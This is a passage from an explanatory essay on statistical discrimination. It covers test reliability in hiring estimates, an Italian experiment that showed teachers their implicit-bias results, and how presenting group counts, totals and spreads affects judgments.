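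With the test of reliability 0.6, where ability contributes 60 points of variance and luck 40, the two applicants who both score 110 should get estimates 2 points apart. An employer could know both group averages exactly and apply the formula correctly, but think the spread of ability within each group is half as wide as it is. Because variance is the square of the spread, this employer would put the variance of ability at 15 instead of 60. The reliability would then appear to be 15/55, or 0.27, and the estimates would be 3.6 points apart. A chart showing the spread might bring the estimates closer together, but this would have to be tested in an experiment.

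### Telling people about their own bias

People who judge others can also be given information about themselves. In *Revealing Stereotypes* (2024), Alesina, Carlana and colleagues studied middle-school teachers in northern Italy, who gave immigrant pupils grades about 0.1 points lower, on a scale from 3 to 10, than native pupils with the same results on anonymously graded national tests. The teachers took an Implicit Association Test that paired names such as Fatima and Francesca with words such as "smart" and "lazy". About two-thirds showed a moderate or severe association of immigrants with the negative words.

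The researchers offered the teachers in 65 schools their own results by email. A random half of the schools received them just before the January grades, and the other half within two weeks afterwards. In the schools that received them early, the gap between native and immigrant pupils' grades was 0.35 points smaller, with immigrant pupils' grades about 0.2 points higher and native pupils' grades about 0.15 points lower. The grades came from school records, and the teachers did not know that the researchers could see them.

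The email contained no figures about how well immigrant pupils do, so it could not have directly corrected a false belief about their average. It may have made teachers more careful about decisions they had some freedom over, such as whether to round a mark up. Some of them probably overcorrected. When the researchers converted the effect to end-of-year grades, it was still 0.23 points, more than twice the original gap between equally able pupils, although the two figures come from different pupils and years. In a 2018 version of the paper, Alesina and colleagues warned that the message might also change the behaviour of teachers who had not been biased.

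A second experiment, with 179 other teachers, supports the same conclusion. All of them received a general message about bias against immigrants, and half also received their own test result. About three weeks later they graded ten short tests that the researchers had randomly labeled with immigrant or native names. On average, seeing their own result had no effect on teachers' grading beyond that of the general message. Teachers with strong negative associations changed their grading only if they had seen their own result, and the change came mainly from those who were surprised by it. But teachers with no such association who received only the general message gave tests with immigrant names 0.42 points more than equally good tests with native names.

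### Figures compared with lessons

The studies that gave people information came closer to measuring how real people are treated than the studies that taught statistics or genetics. The employers in Bohren's study and the participants in Hagmann's made choices about individual workers that affected their own pay, and the Italian teachers graded their own pupils. Most of the statistics and genetics lessons ended with questionnaires about reasoning or beliefs.

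The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because the outcomes differ so much. A short lesson on small samples doubled the share of everyday problems that people answered with good statistical reasoning. Seeing six averages halved the gap in offers between American and Indian workers. The lesson's effect may disappear when someone has to choose between two applicants, whereas the averages directly changed the offers people made.

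Lessons probably last longer than figures people are simply given, since people who had learned to turn percentages into counts still did better weeks later. The employers in Bohren's experiment saw the figures and made their new offers in the same session, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have remembered the figures a month later. The Italian teachers who graded tests online did so about three weeks after receiving their message, but there is no long-term measure of the effect in schools because every teacher had received the result by mid-February.

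A figure also applies to fewer situations than a general rule. An employer who learns that Americans and Indians do about equally well on maths questions learns nothing about how they would do at writing, and the averages may change as different people apply. By contrast, someone who has learned to ask how large the pool was can ask that about any list.

Better figures and statistical teaching can each fail without the other. Tilcsik's managers had a reason to use group averages but did not have the averages, while Hagmann's participants had a true figure but did not know how to interpret it. Both groups hired fewer women. Teaching people to divide by the size of the pool would probably keep them from misreading Hagmann's figures, and it is much simpler than teaching Bayes' rule.

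### Which presentations help

The easiest improvement is to report how many people in each group succeeded out of the group's total. "Eight of the ten best performers are men" and "8 of 80 men and 2 of 20 women made the top ten" describe the same result, but only the second shows that the sexes did equally well. Both sentences count people, so using counts is not enough without the group totals. People also learn to solve Bayesian problems most easily when the figures include those totals.

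Giving a single average for each group is safer than giving a list of winners, but the average should be shown with the spread. Among the charts that Holder and Xiong tested, prediction intervals and dots for individuals work better than intervals for the average, even though scientists are used to the latter. Among Bohren's workers, men scored 3.3 questions higher than women on average, while the typical spread within each sex was about 8.6 questions. If the scores followed bell curves, a random man would beat a random woman about 61% of the time. An employer who sees that figure next to the two averages has less reason to treat a woman's application as weak.

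None of these presentations removes a real difference between groups. An employer who reads the maths scores correctly, accounting for their spread and the sizes of the groups, still has reason to offer an unknown woman about 3 cents less than an unknown man. Only information about the individual woman would change that. A test with a reliability of 0.9 would cut the gap between the offers to a man and a woman with the same score to about a third of a cent.
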